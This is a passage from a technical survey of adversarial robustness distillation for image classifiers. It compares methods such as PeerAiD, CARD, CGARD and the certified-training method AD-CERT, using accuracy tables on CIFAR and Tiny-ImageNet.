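The 2025 paper argues that the size gap between teacher and student does not fully explain why robust teachers fail, while the 2026 paper attributes the unlearnable set to the student's small size. These claims are compatible if the student's capacity and the teacher's confidence matter, but the teacher's size does not. In that case, Zi and colleagues were right that a small network cannot reproduce everything a strong teacher has learned, but a large teacher does no harm as long as it has low confidence on the right examples. One such teacher is the WideResNet-70-16 with 64.20% robust accuracy, which is far larger than its student.

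The failures of two of the 15 teachers in the 2025 paper are harder to explain by the students' limited capacity. One teacher was a ResNet-18, the same design as the students, and the other was a close variant. Their own AutoAttack accuracies were 55.54% and 58.50%, but their students averaged only 45.37% and 46.72%, about the same as TRADES without a teacher. A ResNet-18 can represent whatever another ResNet-18 has learned, so capacity alone cannot explain the gap.

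Both of these teachers came from research on training with generated images. A likely explanation is that they learned from data the student never saw, and became confident about CIFAR-10 images that a network cannot learn robustly from 50,000 examples. If so, whether an image is "unlearnable" depends on the training set as well as the network, and giving the student more images might help as much as changing its teacher. This possibility is important because the leaderboard relies on synthetic images. Lee and Chung write in the 2025 paper that they do not know why strong networks become so confident.

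The theorems' assumptions are also far from real networks. The theorems require d, the number of values per patch, to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of training images. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, that would mean billions of values per patch, while a whole image has 3,072. The theorems allow only a handful of unlearnable images, at most on the order of log d, while a ResNet-18 has 5,217. The simulation also breaks the first condition, with 100 values per patch and 200 images, but it still shows the predicted pattern. This suggests that the effect is more general than the proof.

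The training attack in the model is weaker than PGD because it cannot alter the noise patches, although the attacker at test time can. Real PGD alters every pixel, so it might expose some of the memorised patterns during training and make them less useful to the student. Lee and Chung argue that failure under such a mild attack shows that the problem lies in the teacher's labels. But the restriction could also make memorisation easier than it is in practice.

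Nearly all the experiments use small images and small students. On Tiny-ImageNet, Lee and Chung found 25,391 unlearnable images among 100,000 for a variant of ResNet-18, so such images exist there too, but they have not tested the selection rule at the scale of ImageNet. The same two researchers in South Korea wrote both papers. The basic observation that robust teachers can fail is better supported, since Zi and colleagues and Goldblum and colleagues had each seen some form of it. The explanation of why they fail rests mainly on the experiments with shuffled labels, mixed labels, and early and late checkpoints, which another group could repeat with a single graphics card.

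## Adapting the teacher, and teaching networks that can be verified, 2024 to 2026

Lee and Chung's entropy rule picks the most suitable teacher from a set of already trained networks. Other researchers have tried adapting the teacher to the student, either by training the two together or by using the student to correct the teacher afterwards. A separate line of work uses PGD-trained teachers for a stricter goal, which is to train students whose robustness a computer program can prove.

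### PeerAiD and a teacher that learns with the student

Jung, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *PeerAiD*, started from the problem that had led to IAD: a fixed teacher gets worse at classifying the student's adversarial examples as the student improves. IAD trusts the teacher less on such images. PeerAiD drops the fixed teacher and trains a new network, the peer, from random weights alongside the student. Each training step works as follows, with p for the peer's distribution and q for the student's:

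1. Attack the student with PGD, raising KL(p(x) ‖ q(x′)).
2. Train the peer on the attacked images x′ with the true labels, plus a term that pulls it towards the student's output.
3. Train the student on the same images.

The student's loss has three terms:

$$L = \lambda_1\big(-\log q_y(x')\big) + \lambda_2 T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,q(x')\big) + \lambda_3 T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big)$$

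PeerAiD never attacks the peer, so the peer has a much easier task than a network in PGD-AT. Jung and colleagues compared it with two fixed teachers on CIFAR-100, using ResNet-18 networks and a 20-step PGD attack. The robust teacher's figures match those of their PGD-AT network:

| Teacher | Clean | Attack on the teacher | Attack on the student, shown to the teacher | Student's own robust accuracy |
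|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | 75.63% | 0.00% | 69.19% | 29.69% |
| PGD-AT | 57.30% | 24.15% | 39.46% | 24.48% |
| Ordinary training | 75.48% | 0.00% | 43.05% | 14.39% |

The peer cannot resist attacks on itself, but it classifies most of the student's adversarial examples correctly and keeps the clean accuracy of an ordinary network. The student trained with the PGD-AT teacher was hardly more robust than that teacher.

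How the peer helps is less clear. The supplement to *PeerAiD* (2024) gives the weight $\lambda_2$ as 0 on both CIFAR datasets and 0.035 on Tiny-ImageNet, where the true label has a weight of 35. With these settings the student learns almost nothing directly from the peer's soft labels, so the peer acts mainly through the attack. The rest of the student's loss is the PGD-AT loss plus a TRADES penalty. This makes the large gaps between students in the table hard to explain, unless the comparison used a larger $\lambda_2$.

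On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with PeerAiD reached 85.01% accuracy on clean images and 52.57% under AutoAttack. The next-best method under AutoAttack, RSLAD with a TRADES teacher of the same size, reached 81.00% and 51.03%. Part of PeerAiD's lead comes from weight averaging, which most of the other methods did not use. On Tiny-ImageNet, PeerAiD scored 21.67% under AutoAttack with averaging and 20.00% without it. Chen and colleagues' two-teacher method, which also averages weights, scored 20.01%, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower than that of PeerAiD without averaging.

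PeerAiD saves time over RSLAD only when a trained teacher isn't already available. With WideResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-100, PeerAiD took 30.5 hours on one graphics card. RSLAD took 37.9 hours including the teacher's training and 26.2 hours without it.

*ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) also lets the teacher change, but its aim is to serve many devices with one training run. The students are smaller versions of the teacher that share its weights, so each update to a student also changes the teacher. *ProARD* trains the largest network with TRADES, then distils it into smaller and smaller versions with RSLAD's loss. Sampling the versions from largest to smallest gave about 13 points more clean accuracy and 14 points more robust accuracy than sampling them at random.

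### CARD and a student that corrects its teacher

In October 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, proposed using the finished student to improve its teacher. Cyclic adversarial robustness distillation (CARD) has three stages:

1. **Distil.** Freeze the teacher and train the student with an existing method, in most experiments AdaAD, which runs the teacher inside the attack.
2. **Refine.** Freeze the student and train the teacher for 20 epochs to match the student's answers.
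3. **Resume.** Freeze the refined teacher and train the same student for another 30 epochs with its original loss.

With q for the frozen student and p for the teacher, the loss in the second stage is

$$L_{refine} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x_{adv})\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_{inv})\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

The first term uses RSLAD's attack and attacked-image loss with the teacher and student swapped. PGD searches for the image $x_{adv}$ on which the teacher's output differs most from the student's output on the clean image. Training then moves the teacher's output on $x_{adv}$ closer to that clean output.

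The second term uses an "inverse adversarial" image, $x_{inv}$. PGD normally raises the loss, but here it lowers the student's loss on the true label, within the same budget of 8/255. The teacher learns to give the clean image the same output that the student gives $x_{inv}$. On CIFAR-10 the student classified more than 96% of these easier images correctly, though some of that accuracy comes from using the true label to find them rather than from what the student learned. The weight λ was 0.2 in the first cycle.

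### When a weaker network's answers are safe to copy

The obvious danger is that the teacher copies the student's mistakes. Li and colleagues derived a condition under which a correct answer survives the copying. Let the student's margin m be its probability for the true class minus its highest probability for any other class. If the margin is positive and

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) < \frac{m^2}{2}$$

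then the teacher also gives the true class its highest probability.

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of their absolute differences, and no single probability can differ by more than this distance. The margin can therefore shrink by at most twice the distance. Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the KL divergence is below m²/2, the distance is below m/2, and the margin stays positive.

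Suppose the student's output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the first class is correct. The margin is 0.5, so the divergence must stay below 0.125. A teacher output of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has a divergence of about 0.085, which is within the limit. An output of (0.4, 0.45, 0.15) has a divergence of about 0.19 and gets the class wrong. For a less certain student, with an output of (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), the limit falls to 0.00125, so the guarantee applies only when the teacher's and student's outputs are nearly identical.

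The condition gives no protection where the student is wrong. A second theorem shows that the refined teacher's error rate is at most the error rate of the student's feedback plus the share of images on which the student is right but the teacher has not matched it closely enough. This bound can be higher than the teacher's error before refinement, so it does not guarantee an improvement. For attacked images, the bound covers only those the search found, not every point in the box.

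### What the cycle gained

The gains from refinement were small. Refinement raised the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 teacher on CIFAR-10 from 84.57% to 84.63%, and its accuracy under a ten-step attack from 58.32% to 59.10%. The ResNet-18 student's clean accuracy then rose from 84.05% to 84.15%, and its AutoAttack accuracy from 51.90% to 52.26%. Across 12 combinations of teacher, student, base method and dataset on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, one cycle raised the student's AutoAttack accuracy by 0.03 to 0.85 points, and by about 0.4 on average. A second cycle brought no consistent gain.

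Part of the improvement comes from the 30 additional epochs. On CIFAR-100, a MobileNetV2 student had 25.55% accuracy under AutoAttack after AdaAD, 26.15% after more training with the unchanged teacher, and 26.40% after the full cycle. Refining the teacher thus accounts for 0.25 points of the 0.85-point gain, and for 0.27 of the 0.39-point gain with a ResNet-18.

Li and colleagues also refined the teacher with true labels instead of the student's predictions, which amounts to PGD-AT with an added clean-image term. The ResNet-18 student's clean accuracy rose from 58.91% to 61.85%, but its AutoAttack accuracy fell from 27.80% to 23.64%. This fits Lee and Chung's finding that hard labels make a teacher too confident on images the student cannot learn robustly. Refining the teacher with the student's soft predictions avoided this drop in robustness.

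### CGARD and inputs the teacher finds easy

The same group took another approach in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026), also from October. Its method, CGARD, keeps the teacher fixed but uses its outputs on two images near each training image. One, x′, is adversarial for the student. On the other, x″, the teacher's loss against the true label must be no higher than on the clean image.

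PGD searches for both at once, in ten steps of 2/255. Each step moves them to increase the disagreement between the student's output on x′ and the teacher's output on x″. If a step makes x″ harder for the teacher than the clean image, the search resets x″ to the clean image. The student then trains on

$$L_{CGARD} = 0.3\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x'')\,\|\,q(x')\big) + 0.7\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,q(x')\big)$$

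Both terms compare the student's output on the same image with a teacher output, so they train the student towards a weighted average of the two teacher outputs. If the teacher gives the true class 0.9 on x″ and 0.5 on x′, the student's target is 0.62. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached about 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with either term alone and 52.46% with both. Searching for the two images one after the other instead of jointly lowered this to 51.01% but raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

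CARD and CGARD used the same WideResNet-34-10 teacher, so their results are comparable. All the students are ResNet-18 networks, and PeerAiD trains its own peer instead of using the teacher:

| Training | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | Clean, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 84.75% | 54.33% | 59.40% | 29.19% |
| PGD-AT, no teacher | 82.50% | 48.04% | 57.52% | 24.68% |
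| PeerAiD | 82.63% | 50.25% | 56.76% | 27.97% |
| RSLAD | 82.98% | 51.49% | 56.55% | 28.00% |
| AdaAD | 84.28% | 52.02% | 58.91% | 27.80% |
| AdaAD with gradient matching | 83.78% | 52.65% | 58.49% | 28.17% |
| CGARD | 82.96% | 52.46% | 56.93% | 28.49% |
| CARD on AdaAD | 84.45% | 52.22% | 59.66% | 28.19% |
| CARD on AdaAD with gradient matching | 84.06% | 53.10% | 58.62% | 29.00% |

The CGARD paper leaves out AdaAD with gradient matching, which beat CGARD on CIFAR-10 in this comparison. PeerAiD did worse than RSLAD here but better in the PeerAiD paper, where RSLAD had a weaker teacher. All the methods with a fixed teacher scored within 1.6 points of each other on CIFAR-10, a far smaller spread than Lee and Chung found between teachers.

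Li and colleagues trained the teacher in these experiments with squeeze training, not PGD-AT. Squeeze training uses adversarial examples and nearby images with unusually low loss. *PeerAiD* used TRADES teachers for the methods it was compared with, and *ProARD* starts with TRADES. The only PGD-AT teacher in this group of papers is the one Jung and colleagues compared their peer to.

### Empirical and certified robustness

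The robust accuracies so far in this section are empirical, meaning that each is the share of images on which a particular attack failed. A stronger attack might succeed on some of those images, as exact solvers had found adversarial changes that PGD missed on small networks. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a verification program proves that no change within the budget can make the network's answer wrong, so it can never exceed the accuracy under an attack within that budget.

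For each image, the verifier must prove that the true class has the highest logit everywhere in the box. Exact verification can take time exponential in the size of the network. Verifiers therefore compute bounds on the logits first, then split the problem into smaller cases if the bounds are too loose.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the bounding method that needs the least computation. It passes the whole box through the network instead of a single image. Each layer takes a lower and an upper limit for every input and computes the limits for its outputs. If a layer has weights W and its inputs can vary by r around their centres, its outputs can vary by |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

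IBP bounds are valid but loose, because they treat the values in a layer as independent. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between −1 and 1, and one layer computes $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = x_1 - x_2$. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, IBP gives a range of −4 to 4, although $a + b = 2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

Nothing in adversarial training keeps these intervals narrow, so verifiers usually fail on an adversarially trained network even if it is robust. Certified training puts the bounds into the loss, which makes proofs possible, but the resulting networks do much worse on clean images.

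### The AD-CERT loss

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, by Matteo Melis and two colleagues at Queen's University Belfast, combines distillation with interval bounds. Their method, AD-CERT, dates from June 2026. Let $m_i$ be the IBP lower bound on the true class's lead over class i, in logits. The loss is

$$L_{AD\text{-}CERT} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big) + \alpha \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-m_i}\Big)$$

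The first term is the ARD loss at a temperature of 1, without true labels. The second term does not use the teacher. It is the cross-entropy the student would have if every logit were as bad as its interval allows, so it is never lower than the true worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, α was 0.01 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

The soft label may suit this combination, because the endless push of a hard label encourages large weights and therefore wide intervals.

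### Teachers and students at two budgets

Teacher and student were both seven-layer convolutional networks. The verifier first tried cheap bounds and then stronger ones, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Budget | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
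| 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The teachers' "about 0%" comes from ten images, none of which the verifier could prove robust within the limit. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 26%, and it does not show that the teacher is easy to fool. For the students, the verifier proved nearly every image that withstood AutoAttack to be robust. At 8/255, verified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack differ by less than a percentage point.

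The teacher at 2/255 is a plain PGD-trained network. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues combined PGD training with EDAC, a technique that aims for less confident adversarial examples. They also tried two plain PGD-AT teachers, which scored 35.93% under AutoAttack after 240 epochs of training and 42.55% after 30. Robust overfitting probably explains why longer training gave a weaker teacher. The certified accuracies of their students were much closer, at 35.21% and 35.61%. The EDAC teacher's student reached 35.84%.

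The robust teacher also adds little, about half a point of certified accuracy. The earlier method MTL-IBP combines the same interval loss with PGD training on hard labels. Its certified accuracy was 64.41% at 2/255 and 35.41% at 8/255, so AD-CERT improved on it by 0.7 and 0.4 points. A non-robust teacher gave 35.37% at 8/255. Most of the certified accuracy therefore comes from the interval term.

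### Which distillation loss keeps the robustness

To see what the distillation term does by itself, Melis and colleagues removed the interval term and distilled CIFAR-10 teachers into students of the same design with four losses:

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | 78.95% | 42.48% |
| Soft labels on clean images | 89.89% | 30.72% | 81.32% | 0.52% |
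| ARD, soft labels only | 88.64% | 73.62% | 77.08% | 41.64% |
| RSLAD | 87.88% | 73.32% | 76.47% | 42.38% |
| Feature matching under attack | 89.52% | 73.55% | 78.95% | 37.49% |

They describe both teachers as PGD-trained, but the figures for the 8/255 teacher match a network that they list elsewhere as EDAC-trained. The results at 2/255 are therefore more reliable evidence about PGD-AT teachers. Distillation on clean images lost more than 41 points of robust accuracy at both budgets, even though student and teacher had the same design. Goldblum and colleagues saw the same effect on another network in 2019, and these results show that the student's smaller size can't be the only cause. At 2/255, the three losses that use attacks on the student made it about a point more robust than its teacher.

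Feature matching comes from CC-DIST, the closest competing method to AD-CERT, which De Palma (2026) presented in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. CC-DIST also uses teachers with the same architecture as the student, trained only on adversarial examples. It matches the activations before the last layer instead of the output probabilities, and its distillation term includes the interval bounds on those activations.

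At 2/255, CC-DIST has higher clean accuracy, while AD-CERT has slightly higher certified accuracy. De Palma's own CC-DIST student reached 81.55% clean and 64.60% certified accuracy, against 79.21% and 65.08% for AD-CERT. When Melis and colleagues reran CC-DIST with their own teacher and training code, its certified accuracy was only 59.80%, though they acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap. The 0.5-point difference between each group's best result is probably a fairer estimate of AD-CERT's advantage in certified accuracy than the larger gap in the rerun.

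### Why clean accuracy falls

AD-CERT students were 9.5 points less accurate than their teachers on clean images at 2/255 and 19.9 points less accurate at 8/255. The drop comes from the interval term rather than from distillation. At 8/255, the student distilled without the term scored 77.08% on clean images, while the student distilled with it, apparently from the same teacher, scored 53.49%. At 2/255, adding the term lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 79.21%.

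The interval term penalises the student for outputs that its bounds allow but no real image can produce. The student can reduce this penalty only by keeping its intervals narrow, which limits how strongly its layers can respond to fine differences between classes. A larger budget makes the starting intervals wider, so the restriction is tighter. Training with the interval loss alone, without an attack or a teacher, gave only 67.49% clean accuracy at 2/255 and 48.51% at 8/255.

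Lowering α relaxes the restriction. Melis and colleagues tried eight values between 0.0005 and 0.05 on Tiny-ImageNet at a budget of 1/255. Clean and AutoAttack accuracy rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the intervals became too wide for the verifier.

A different network design can avoid part of this trade-off. SortNet, whose layers are built to limit how much a change in the input can change the output, reached 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, better than AD-CERT on both. At 2/255 it did much worse than AD-CERT, with 67.72% clean and 56.94% certified accuracy. Certification can also take much longer than training. The AD-CERT student for 2/255 took about 7 hours to train and about three days to certify on the test images.
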